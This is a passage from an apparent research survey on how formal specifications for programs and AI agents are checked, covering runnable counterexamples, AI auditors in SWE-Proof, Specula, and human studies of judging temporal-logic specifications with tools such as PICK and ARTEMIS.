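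A further check on the second benchmark tested the specifications more directly by turning each postcondition into a program and running it on correct and incorrect outputs. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed this check and a comparison of their preconditions with a reference. A correct program can therefore have a valid proof even though its specification would also accept an incorrect program.

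### Faults that take several runs to see

Secrecy is a property of several runs taken together. Suppose anyone can see whether the file agent is "busy" or "idle", and nobody should learn from this whether the user keeps a folder of medical records. An agent that always shows "busy" keeps the secret, and so does one that always shows "idle". A leaky agent shows "busy" if the folder exists and "idle" if it doesn't. But each run of the leaky agent is also a possible run of one of the other two, so a rule that is applied to one run at a time and accepts both of them must also accept the leaky agent.

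A pair of runs shows a leak if their inputs differ only in the secret but their public outputs differ. A machine can check both conditions and confirm that the specification permits both runs. The usual method is to run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one trace, which an ordinary formula can then describe.

Shashank uses the same method to find questions that a request leaves open. The tool searches for two behaviours that share a history and both comply, but then produce different outputs. For example, the shop's checkout rules don't specify how to round half a cent, so they allow a price of either 4 or 5 cents for a member's five-cent order.

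Some secrecy rules require a matching run to exist. For example, a rule might require that anything an outsider sees when a folder exists could also be seen without it. To show a violation, a critic needs one run with the folder and a proof that no run without it looks the same to the outsider.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

The repaired file rule has words for approving and deleting, but none for files. If the user approves the deletion of file A, the trace is "approve, delete" whether the agent then deletes file A or file B.

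The prose objection "the rule ignores which file the user approved" is therefore correct, and rewording the rule in the same vocabulary cannot fix the defect. Let e map a full story to its trace, and let s be the agreed deletion and s′ the wrong one. Since e(s) = e(s′), any set P of permitted traces permits both deletions or neither. If it permits both, the specification is too weak because it allows the wrong deletion. If it permits neither, the specification is too strong because it forbids the agreed one. This argument covers every rule that can be written in that vocabulary, whereas a counterexample shows that one rule is faulty.

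Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found a missing concept behind many of their faulty access rules. The word "only" in a policy usually applied to the subsection where it appeared, but the system's data had no attribute for subsections. It did have one for the client organisation, but limiting each rule to the right client fixed just 11 of 79 faulty rules. Counterexamples were easy to find using the existing attributes, but the lack of a subsection attribute made the rules harder to repair.

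Missing names can also make a rule apply to nothing. In one test, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati deliberately wrote rules using everyday terms from the policy's prose, such as "create" where the system had only "createOneTimeWorkOrder" and "createRecurrentWorkOrder". All six rules passed the check for wrongful refusals because none of them applied to anything.

### From a sentence to a trace

To make the objection about files checkable, a critic first has to add file names to the events, so that the two stories become "approve A, delete B" and "approve A, delete A". The old rule doesn't apply directly to traces with file names, but erasing the names turns both back into "approve, delete", which the rule permits. A machine can erase the names and run the check, so nobody has to write a new rule before confirming that the old one permits deleting the wrong file.

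The new names also make a repair possible. For every file f, the rule becomes:

G(delete(f) → Y((not delete(f)) S approve(f)))

Each deletion now needs an earlier approval of the same file, with no deletion of that file in between.

| Trace | Repaired rule, names erased | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| approve A, delete A | permitted | permitted |
| approve A, delete B | permitted | forbidden |
| approve A, approve B, delete A, delete B | forbidden | permitted |
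| approve A, delete A, delete A | forbidden | forbidden |

The new rule also improves on the repaired one in the third trace, where two files are approved in advance. The repaired rule forbade this, but the new one allows it because each file keeps its own approval. The last trace is still ambiguous. It may record an agent that deleted A, found a new file under the same name and deleted that too, or an agent that failed to delete A the first time and tried again. Telling these apart would require another word, for a deletion that fails, and so another round of the same work.

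Each round involves choices that the checker can't make. Somebody has to decide that the file name matters and the time of day doesn't, and that erasing the names fairly represents the information available to the old rule. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, adds such a detail to its approvals. When a message needs an approval, a proven approval is enough only if it is also marked "covers = true".

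### Parts and assumptions outside the model

An agent can destroy a photograph without deleting it, for instance by overwriting the file with blanks. The file rule has no term for overwriting, so a checker will either reject the event or skip it and permit the run. A critic can describe this gap in prose immediately, but a trace can't show it until somebody adds overwriting to the model. *Spec-Harness* has a similar gap. Its checks don't cover what a function must leave unchanged, so it could miss a specification that lets a function return the right answer while damaging other data.

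Sometimes the part left out is a proof. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys, computes a different function from the one the standard defines. The proof linking the program to this specification was on a list of files that the verifier accepted without checking, so a mismatch would not have made a proof fail. If the allegation is right, an input for which the specification and the standard give different outputs would be a checkable counterexample.

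Assumptions about the environment are harder to attack with a trace. Suppose the file agent's specification assumes that every approval comes from the user, and a critic presents a run in which a script clicks "approve" and the agent deletes a file. A checker will confirm that the specification permits the deletion, since its guarantees apply only when its assumption holds. But the authors can reply that no such script exists. The dispute is then about what runs on the user's computer, and a log of a script clicking the button would settle it.

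A machine can catch some bad assumptions. Shashank's tool looks for those that would leave the environment without any legal move. It missed one in a formalisation of a hardware queue's documentation, which included an instruction that senders not add items when the queue was full. An AI system turned this instruction into an assumption, which passed the test because senders can always wait. The vacuity check then found two rules that could no longer apply, and a comparison with a second AI system's version showed that the whole formalisation had become weaker.

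False assumptions in mathematics can be just as hard to notice. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a geometry proof in Lean that assumes some published results. An AI agent trying to extend the proof found two problems with these assumptions. One was a published claim that was false, although the Lean version stated it accurately. The other was a mismatch between the formal statement and its source. Deriving a contradiction from them in Lean would have been difficult, so a check for contradictory assumptions could easily have missed both.

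### Someone has to raise the doubt first

Shashank's tool partly automates the step from prose to example. Two AI systems separately translate each requirement into a formal rule. If the translations disagree, a solver looks for the simplest behaviour that one accepts and the other rejects, and the tool presents it as a question to the person who made the request. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements involved a real error.

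The method fails when both translations contain the same mistake. One request described a gift card with a limit of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. It required an error for "a load that would take it over" the limit, without mentioning whether the bonus counts. Under the literal rule, a load of $495.01 is acceptable, even though the bonus then pushes the card over the limit. Both translators counted the bonus and rejected the load, and so did the three models that wrote the code. Because the translations agreed, the tool certified three programs that broke the literal rule.

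Another AI system had already flagged the phrase as ambiguous for the limit, but not for the rule about loads. Shashank then added a translator told to use the reading nobody had chosen. This produced the missing disagreement, and the false certificates disappeared. The solver could supply an example only after the other system had flagged the phrase in prose.

Plain questions also caught more faults in a test on short programming problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The tool finished reviewing 53 of the 60 rewritten problems. It raised a question backed by a solver's result on 34 of them, and on 27 of those the question included a concrete function call. The same AI model without the tool, told to ask before writing code, raised questions about 56 of the 60. False alarms were rare for both. On the original problems, the tool raised solver-backed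 questions about 3 of 19, and the model alone raised questions about 1 of 20.

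## What happens when AI objections must be run before they count?

Several recent systems count a critic's objection only after someone has built an example that a machine can run, such as a wrong program that passes verification. This filters out objections that only sound plausible, but it may also filter out true ones.

The practice predates AI critics. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues presented tools for testing specifications and used them to find ten specification faults across six verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon. They had reason to think that careful reading wasn't enough. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in a verified smart contract (a program that moves money on a blockchain). Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof had succeeded despite the flaw, and manual inspection had missed the problem.

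One of Goldweber and colleagues' tools makes small changes to a specification and checks whether the existing proof still succeeds. Suppose a specification requires a function to return a position no greater than the length of a list. If the proof also succeeds with "less than the length", the specification permits an answer that the program never gives. This extra permission may be a fault or deliberate, so the researchers treat it only as a hint. A developer who suspects a fault can follow up with a small proof that the specification permits a particular result, but the developer still decides whether that result is bad.

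Ma and colleagues give most of this work to AI agents. *SWE-Proof* takes 500 issues (reports of faults in open-source Python projects) and gives each one a formal specification, a fix and a proof that the fix meets the specification. The agents that write a specification can see the project maintainers' eventual fix. Other agents, which cannot see that fix, then attack the specification. Under the paper's rule, a wrong program that passes verification counts as a verdict, but an "attacker's opinion that a specification is weak" does not.

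### Twenty attacks on a one-line fix

One of the issues concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. When a program deletes a stored object, Django normally also clears the object's identifier in memory, so other code doesn't mistake the object for one that still exists. A shortcut for simple objects skipped this step, and the maintainers fixed it with one line of code.

The specification has to cover more than that line. In the version for Nagini, a verifier for annotated Python, the program may send only one deletion request. If the deletion succeeds, the program must blank the identifier and report the number of deleted rows that the database returned for that deletion. If the database rejects the request, the identifier must stay as it was.

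An AI auditor wrote twenty programs intended to meet these conditions while doing something wrong. One left the identifier in place, as in the original fault. Another blanked it only if it wasn't zero, and another did everything correctly and then looped forever. Nagini rejected eighteen of the twenty. It gave no verdict on one more because it couldn't translate a construction the program used.

The remaining program passed verification. It blanks the identifier before asking the database to delete the row, and restores it if the database refuses. Verification established that the specification permits this program, but Ma and colleagues also turned the program into a real change to Django, and it passed all the project's tests. They concluded that the specification should permit the program, which is a correct fix that does things in a different order. The tests stood in for intent, and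 without them the auditor would have reported a fault in a good specification.

An auditor did find two wrong programs that satisfied an earlier version of the same specification. One discarded the count that the deletion returned and used the database's record of its last deletion instead. Reading that record would take a second query in real Django, and the project's tests allow only one.

Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that a program has no permission to read the database's records, instead of adding a clause against each trick. The rewrite also blocks variants that nobody has thought of. They warn against the easier repair of adding preconditions until the auditor's example no longer passes, because a specification patched that way drifts away from the task.

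### Searching for wrong answers at random

An ordinary program can sometimes find a runnable objection without an AI auditor. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) use one in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. For each test case, the program checks that the specification allows the input and accepts the right output. It then tries other outputs, some random and some made by slightly changing the right one, and reports any that the specification accepts.

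One of their examples is a function that decides whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. A draft specification required the list to be of this kind if the answer is "true", but placed no condition on the answer "false". The search found that the specification accepts "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, although the right answer is "true". A program that always answers "false" would therefore satisfy the specification.

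Feng and colleagues ran the search on the reference specifications of *VERINA* and a similar collection, CLEVER. They found problems in 34 of 350 entries (about 10%), a few of them with an AI prover. The specification was too weak in 28 entries (8%). The random search alone found 31 of the problems within a day on a laptop.

They then reported the 34 problems to the collections' creators, who acknowledged 33. This is unusually good evidence for the intent claim because it comes from the specifications' authors rather than a stand-in.

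The search did less well on specifications that their own system had written, catching two of the seven faulty ones that had got past an AI judge. The other five were all too strong. Three imposed a restriction that every test case happened to satisfy, and two added a rule nobody had asked for, such as a way to break ties. The method may encourage unrequested tie-breaking rules because it assumes that each input has one right output. It therefore rejects a specification that properly allows either of two answers and accepts one that picks between them arbitrarily.

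### Which objections a run can settle

Ma and colleagues send four auditors against each specification, and each auditor has to produce something different.

| Auditor | What it must produce | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A wrong program that satisfies the specification | The verifier, then the project's tests |
| Fidelity | A step at which the verified program and the real fix part ways | A check against the project's code |
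| Disclosure | The fix, reconstructed from the text that a solver would see | A comparison with the maintainers' fix |
| Faithfulness | A scenario in which the specification and the issue disagree | The judgement of AI models |

The disclosure auditor exists because *SWE-Proof* also tests AI agents, and a specification that revealed the answer would spoil the test.

The paper describes mechanical ways to settle claims about strength, fidelity and disclosure, and gives the most detail for strength. It describes none for faithfulness, which is a claim about intent.

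The strength auditor broke two of the 3,002 specifications in the finished collection, and the faithfulness auditor objected to none. The paper counts each language version of a specification separately. These figures don't measure how good the auditors are, because every successful attack had already sent an earlier draft back for revision. For a better test, Ma and colleagues tried the auditors on specifications that hadn't been through this process.

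### A vote on what the issue required

In this test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received an issue and the project's code, but not the fix. It had to write a specification and a program that satisfied it. The agents worked in Nagini, Lean and Velvet, a small programming language built inside Lean. In each of four Nagini runs, the program passed verification in at least 499 of 500 cases. Three AI judges then voted on five properties of the specification, and it passed only if a majority accepted all five.

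| Result (% of specifications) | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Made a false assumption about existing code | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Excluded legitimate inputs | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Forbade the intended behaviour | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Accepted a faulty program | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Left out behaviour that the issue required (unfaithful) | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |

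Faithfulness was by far the most common failure, at 42.5% on average. The agents' descriptions were usually correct but left too much out. Results also varied a lot between runs. Across the four Nagini runs, the agent succeeded on 24% of the issues every time, on 28% never, and on the rest only in some runs.

Another Django issue illustrates the judges' objection. A visitor could crash a website by putting a sixteen-digit year into the address of a page with a date field. Python reports one kind of error for an impossible date and another for a number that is too large, and Django handled only the first. The maintainers' fix returns the text "0-0-0" when a number is too large, so that the form rejects the date.

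The agent's specification gave the result as a code, 0 for a valid date and 1 for anything else. All three judges used the verifier to confirm that a correct program satisfied this specification and that the original faulty one didn't. They also tested the agent's assumption about Python's date function against the real function. They then rejected the specification as unfaithful because it didn't mention the returned text and so would accept any text.

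The project's tests could settle this objection, although the verifier couldn't because the specification had no term for the text. In a separate run, an agent wrote a similar specification, passed verification on the first attempt and submitted a patch that returned "1234567821345678-1-1" for the oversized year, which the tests rejected.

It is less clear that the issue itself called for "0-0-0". As Ma and colleagues quote it, the issue describes a crash. The required text comes from the maintainers' fix and its tests. The judges had access to the fix and the test names, but someone who had read only the issue could reasonably have defended a different text.

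In another case, the fix differs from the one proposed in the issue. Someone reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, returned a first threshold above 1 although the thresholds were meant to be probabilities, and proposed capping the values at 1. The maintainers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the tests check for infinity, so a specification that followed the proposal would count as wrong. Ma and colleagues kept such issues and let the specification reveal more than the report does, in 11 to 37 of the 500 cases depending on the formal language. The judges' votes on faithfulness therefore depend partly on whether a specification matches what the maintainers later did.

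### How far to trust the vote

To find out how consistent the judges were, Ma and colleagues had a stronger model audit 2,000 other specifications, which agents had written in Nagini along with a patch. It voted three times on each, without seeing earlier verdicts. On faithfulness, any two votes agreed 93.4% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance. Since 38.4% of the votes were favourable, two votes drawn at random would agree about 52.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa expresses how much of the remaining distance the judges covered:

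(93.4 − 52.7) / (100 − 52.7) ≈ 0.86

The paper reports an agreement score of 0.861, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The original judges scored 0.772. High agreement shows that the verdicts aren't random, but they could still be wrong. All three votes came from the same stronger model, and a misunderstanding built into that model would also raise the agreement.

The verdicts also predicted whether the agent's patch had solved the task, which the judges couldn't see. When the specification failed the audit, 22.3% of the patches failed the project's hidden tests, compared with 2.1% when it passed. The odds of failure were about 13.5 times as high with a bad specification (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.9). Almost all of this association came from two properties, faithfulness and whether the specification forbade the intended behaviour.

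An agent that misreads an issue will probably write both a wrong specification and a wrong patch, so this pattern is to be expected if the judges can detect misreadings. Hard issues could also produce part of it, but Ma and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains it all, partly because the judges also rejected 58.1% of the specifications behind successful patches, so agents often solved a task despite a poor specification. In about three quarters of the cases, they edited the code before they had anything that passed verification, so the specification can't have guided the edit much.

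### Running the objection in the real program

The hidden tests caught the wrong text in the date example, but they often miss errors. Ma and colleagues gave the 500 issues to an agent without any specification or verifier, and its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of them. For each passing patch, an AI adversary then searched for an input that the patch handled incorrectly. A claimed error counted only if a test for it failed on the agent's patch and passed on the maintainers' fix. After this audit, only 58.2% of the issues still counted as solved.

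The drop is 26.8 percentage points, measured across all issues. The paper describes it as 26.8% of the patches that had passed, but the percentages correspond to 134 of 425 passing patches, or about 31.5%. According to an appendix passage, this audit had not taken place, but the results table reports it, so the passage is probably out of date. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of larger tasks, the audit cut the pass rate from 61.2% to 17.4%, removing more than two thirds of the passing patches.

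Requiring the maintainers' fix to pass stops the adversary from inventing a demand that the fix itself doesn't meet. Incidental features of the fix can still be treated as requirements. If the fix happens to list results alphabetically, a patch that lists them in another order will fail the comparison even if the order doesn't matter. The audit sets aside claims about things the task doesn't require, but deciding what the task requires is again a judgement about intent. The check can also pass a faulty patch, because an inconclusive search counts as a pass.

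The result also weakens the check in the deletion example, where Ma and colleagues accepted the reordered program partly because it passed the project's tests. In the audit, nearly a third of the patches that had passed such tests differed from the maintainers' fix in a way that counted as an error.

Running an objection in real code can also filter out spurious counterexamples. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read the code of databases and other systems that do many things at once, then write a model of the system and rules it must never break. A model checker looks for a run of the model that breaks a rule, and the agents replay that run in the actual code and package it as a test.

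*Specula* found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems this way. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of them to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Cheng and colleagues state that there were no false positives, because every bug occurs in the real code. But replay shows only that the system can behave in a certain way. Whether that behaviour is a bug depends on whether the rule is right, and the agents inferred the rules from code, documents and past bug reports.

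For example, a textbook rule for databases that keep copies on several servers requires committed data to be in permanent storage. MongoDB has a setting that counts data as committed once most of the servers hold it in memory, which is faster. A run that breaks the textbook rule could therefore replay successfully in MongoDB without being a bug. The agents found this design decision in the project's history and used a weaker rule. The 68 confirmations are therefore better evidence about intent than the 249 successful replays.

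### Requirements that nobody can run

Ma and colleagues also wrote each specification in structured English, using a few fixed sentence patterns such as "WHEN something happens, THEN the system SHALL respond in this way". The English versions can cover more than the formal ones because they can mention things that nobody has modeled. For example, the English version for the Django deletion also requires that the notifications before and after a deletion keep their order. A formal version would first need a model of the notifications.

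Agents then worked on the issues with and without these documents. "Supplied" in the table means the agent received a correct specification instead of writing its own.

| What the agent had | Passed hidden tests (%) | Also passed a further check (%) | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0 | 58.2 | Counterexample audit |
| Its own English requirements | 84.2 | 57.2 | Counterexample audit |
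| Its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6 | 84.0–85.4 | Proof and AI judges |
| Supplied English requirements | 97.8 | 80.0 | Counterexample audit |
| Supplied formal specification | 94.0–96.2 | 93.6–95.0 | Proof and AI judges |

The main text concludes that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The table doesn't support a claim that strong, because the two groups of patches went through different checks beyond the tests. An adversary looked for mistakes in the patches based on English, while those based on formal specifications needed a proof and judges' agreement that the patch matched the proved program. Nobody ran the counterexample audit on the formal-specification patches. As an appendix notes, the comparison doesn't show that English is a weaker way to state requirements than formal specifications.

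Very few patches failed the further check, but about half of the agents' own formal specifications for the successful patches failed the judges' audit. A proof against a specification won't reveal a mistake if the specification leaves out the behaviour that is wrong.

A fairer comparison uses only the results subject to the counterexample audit. In those results, supplying English requirements raised the share of solved issues from 58.2% to 80.0%, although a machine could not check patches directly against the requirements. Part of this gain came from telling agents which functions to edit. Agents that received only that information and wrote their own requirements solved 64.6% of issues.

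On the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, agents did better with English requirements than with formal specifications, even on the hidden tests. They passed on 73.1% of the tasks when given English requirements, 61.2% with no specification, and 55.8 to 59.9% when given a formal one. Ma and colleagues suggest that a formal specification of the central change draws the agent's attention away from everything else that has to change with it.

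For 22 of the 266 Pro tasks, none of the three formal languages could capture the change. Sixteen of these tasks move or rename code. One, for example, adds the prefix "cmd-" to the names of six commands in the web browser qutebrowser. The other six tasks change how code calls a function, how it stores data internally or how it affects the world outside the program. The specifications describe the values that a program computes, and these changes don't alter those values.

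The paper also states that no specification in any of its four languages can distinguish the fix from the fault in such tasks, but its figures suggest that English can. Ma and colleagues rejected 68 task versions, and 66 of those were the same 22 tasks in each of three formal languages, which leaves at most two in English.

An objection such as "the command still has its old name" is also easy to run as a test. The project's own tests distinguish the old code from the new in all 22 tasks. A review that counts only what a verifier can confirm would lose this objection unless it also accepted ordinary tests.

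### The objections nobody counted

None of these designs measures how many true prose objections it loses by counting only the runnable ones. Measuring that would require collecting every suspicion, including those no critic could turn into an example, and asking people who know what the specification was for whether each one is right. Ma and colleagues record each attempted attack and why it failed, but an auditor that suspected a fault and couldn't build a program to show it may have left nothing to record.

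Their figures allow a rough guess at what the vote on faithfulness added. Across the four Nagini runs, 1,002 of 1,997 specifications failed the audit, 559 of them on faithfulness alone. If only the other four properties had counted, the pass rate would have risen from about 50% to 78%. If the judges were right, more than a quarter of the specifications had a fault that only the vote caught. But the judges had the maintainers' fix and a verifier, so a critic with neither might have found far fewer of these faults.

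In the stronger model's audit, the judge had no usable result from a tool in 394 of the 5,864 decisive votes. These votes favoured rejection by four to one and came with lower confidence. Ma and colleagues call them worse votes, and leaving them out kept 1,943 of the 2,000 verdicts the same. But a low-confidence rejection isn't necessarily wrong, since some real faults are hard to demonstrate. A verdict can also stay the same after a true objection is removed, if the other judges rejected the specification for a different reason.

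In Shashank's test on deliberately flawed programming problems, plain questions flagged more of the problems than solver-backed questions did, which suggests that the loss could be substantial. A review can limit the loss and still keep the rule if it doesn't change a specification over an objection that hasn't been run, but passes the objection to a person as a lead, as Goldweber and colleagues do with their hints. In the date example, the sentence "the specification doesn't mention the returned text" would have been enough to make someone try a sixteen-digit year and check the result.

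## Can people tell whether a permitted behaviour is unintended?

When a machine confirms that a specification permits some behaviour, a person still has to decide whether the behaviour was intended. In experiments, people generally do this better by looking at the behaviour than by studying the specification, though they still make a lot of mistakes.

### Reading the specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 adults positions from a game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification that limited how the blue team could move. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds time limits and numerical bounds. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

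Everyone knew that blue should win, so nobody had to guess the intent. The average score was still only 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards approval. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This is a bad habit in a reviewer, because a specification that permits a winning plan may also permit a losing one.

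Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no measurable difference to the scores, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were as confident when wrong as when right.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) required some participants to draw three permitted runs that won the game to call a specification valid, or one permitted run that lost (a counterexample) to call it invalid. One group also had software that rejected any run outside the specification.

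| Group | Correct (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew nothing | 62 | 20 |
| Drew runs, no checking | 66 | 36 |
| Drew runs, with checking | 67 | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy averaged 65%, and guessing would have scored 50% because there were only two possible answers. The earlier average of 45% is not directly comparable because that task had more possible answers.

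Without the checking software, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the specification. But when a specification permitted a loss, the runs drawn for wrong answers were more likely to satisfy it than the runs drawn for right answers. Those participants had followed the rules and drawn three wins, but they had missed the permitted loss. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the other team to catch it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to people, which is a critic's job.

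### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Temporal logic is also easy to misread. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk whose short introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL) contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed several classes of students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating English into LTL, the students in two classes were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. Both groups did better when translating LTL into English, where the students were wrong 23% and 24% of the time and the researchers 15%.

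About half of one class confused plain "until" with "weak until", so they would wrongly expect the file rule, "(not delete) U approve", to permit a session with no approvals or deletions.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without its G, the repaired file rule becomes:

delete → Y((not delete) S approve)

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step, so it forbids a session that opens with a deletion and permits everything else. For example, it permits "approve, delete, delete". An author who thought "always" was implied would see the right condition in the formula and approve a rule that does almost nothing.

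Some of the wrong answers came from a different reading of the phrase rather than a misconception. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues wanted a formula in which the blue light is on now or later. Some students wrote one in which the light is first off and then comes on, which is at least as natural a reading. One class gave 18 formulas that were right for a reading the researchers hadn't had in mind.

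The survey also asked whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. In the class of 57 students, 64 of 513 answers showed an identifiable misconception. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it. This resembles the bias towards approval in their own experiment.

A machine can check whether the specification permits a behaviour, so a reviewer has to judge only whether that behaviour is acceptable. The reviewer can do this without reading the formula.

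### Choosing a formula by judging examples

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK around this division of labour. It works for formal languages in which a machine can compute where two formulas disagree. They tried it on LTL, access-control policies and regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings).

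1. The user describes what they want in ordinary words, and an AI model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four.
2. The tool groups candidates that permit exactly the same behaviours. It then looks for behaviours that some of the remaining candidates permit and others forbid.
3. The user sees two of these behaviours at a time, and accepts or rejects each one or marks it "unsure".
4. Every verdict affects all the candidates. Accepting a behaviour gives an upvote to each candidate that permits it and a downvote to each one that forbids it. Rejecting a behaviour gives a downvote to each candidate that permits it, but no upvotes, so no candidate can win just because the user disliked everything else.
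5. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The process ends when one candidate with enough upvotes is left, or none.

In the paper's sample run, a user wants a pattern for Unix file paths and the AI model supplies four, R1 to R4.

| Path shown | User's verdict | Patterns that match it | Patterns that get a downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | R1, R4 | R2, R3 |
| ../a/ | accept | R2, R4 | R1, R3 |
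| /a | accept | R1, R4 | R2, R3 |
| // | reject | R1 | R1 |

The tool eliminates R3 after the second path, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth. R4 has three upvotes and no downvotes, so the tool selects it. The user has made four easy judgements about file paths without having to read any patterns.

If the user's verdicts rule out every candidate, the user may have misjudged an example, the AI model may have written no suitable candidate, or the user's requirements may conflict. The tool can't identify which of these is the cause. The user can review the earlier verdicts, or reword the request and have the tool apply those verdicts to a new set of candidates.

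### What the examples improved

Prasad and colleagues tested this on three groups of 50 paid volunteers. One group chose from a list of candidates. The other two judged examples, one with the list in view and the other without it. The table shows the percentage who got each problem right.

| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
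| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to a gradebook | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46 | 60 | 64 |

The first four problems used regular expressions. Examples produced large, significant gains on the first two and no significant gain on variable names. For times, the gain was significant only when the list was hidden (p = 0.024), although the paper's text lists this problem among those without a difference. Among the access-control problems, accounting showed a significant gain for both groups with examples. The gradebook result was significant only with the list in view (p = 0.043), and the server result wasn't significant. With fourteen comparisons between examples and the plain list, one or two results as weak as those for times and the gradebook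 could be due to chance.

The wrong choices show why examples help. On the first problem, 19 of the 50 people with only a list chose a pattern that matches only words of even length. The word "aba" reveals the error, because the pattern rejects it even though its second letter is "b". On the dates problem, 19 chose a pattern that rejects 31 January and accepts 31 April. Hardly anyone would approve either result if they saw the date on its own, but the error is hard to spot in a pattern of more than 120 characters. Thirteen people in this group said they used regular expressions regularly, and none of them got both problems right.

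The dates result probably overstates the benefit. None of the candidates was correct, so people who judged examples succeeded by eliminating all of them, which can happen through erratic clicking as well as careful judgement. In the access-control study, one candidate was right, but people who judged examples and got the wrong answer were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to have eliminated everything. The "b" problem is better evidence because people had to end up with the correct pattern.

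Ending up with no policy is still safer than choosing one that is slightly wrong, because people without a policy know they have more work to do. A flaw in a chosen policy may go unnoticed until the wrong person has opened a document.

Prasad and colleagues compared 50 volunteers, who needed no knowledge of LTL, with trained participants from two surveys, one by Greenman and colleagues and a later one. The volunteers judged traces of coloured lights going on and off, and reached the right formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained groups. Most of the advantage came from one of the three problems, where red had to be on in exactly one state.

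However, the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, whereas PICK's candidates always included the correct one. The comparison suggests that people can help select a temporal formula without learning the notation, but it doesn't show that they understand temporal behaviour better than people with training. PICK's participants also got 44% of the cases wrong.

A concrete behaviour isn't always easy to judge, either. The date "10-10-2012" might separate two patterns perfectly, but a user can't tell from it whether the day or the month comes first, as they could from "22-04-2012". Database queries are even harder to judge because a user may have to work through whole tables to check a total, which is partly why Prasad and colleagues left them out. A critic therefore needs an example that is small enough to judge and makes the disputed point visible.

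### Fewer questions and less room for error

Four candidates are manageable, but an AI model may need to write hundreds before one is acceptable. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool for this case. It translates engineering requirements, such as those for a medical ventilator or an autopilot, into temporal logic.

ARTEMIS first has an AI model split a requirement into parts and write each part in a restricted form of English with an exact logical meaning. In one autopilot requirement, the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup" might mean that the pull-up starts immediately, at the next step or at some later time, and the model produces nine candidate readings in all. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares two candidates at a time, so it could need eight traces to narrow them down to one. ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about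 half of the candidates permit and asks the user whether it should be allowed. Either answer rules out about half of the candidates, so three traces are enough.

No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the candidates, so finding the right one among n can take about log₂ n answers. The largest set in the experiments had 726 distinct candidates, so the worst case requires at least ten answers. Across 218 requirements, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, and 2.52 times fewer when there were more than ten candidates. Each of its questions covers one part of a requirement, so its traces also involved fewer variables, 3.33 on average.

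Mendoza and colleagues also report better accuracy, but only for the AI translation. With ten attempts each, ARTEMIS found an expert-accepted formula 1.57 times as often as the best earlier method when using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often when using GPT-4.1. Even with up to 1,000 candidates, ARTEMIS found no acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements.

A program, rather than a person, judged the traces using an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. A real user who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 11 answers in a row right only about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). Each answer permanently removes candidate formulas, so one wrong answer can discard the correct formula.

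This is why PICK requires two votes against a candidate. Suppose someone misjudges one example in ten and sees eight examples. Every misjudgement counts against the correct candidate, so the chance of losing it is:

- with one vote: 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%
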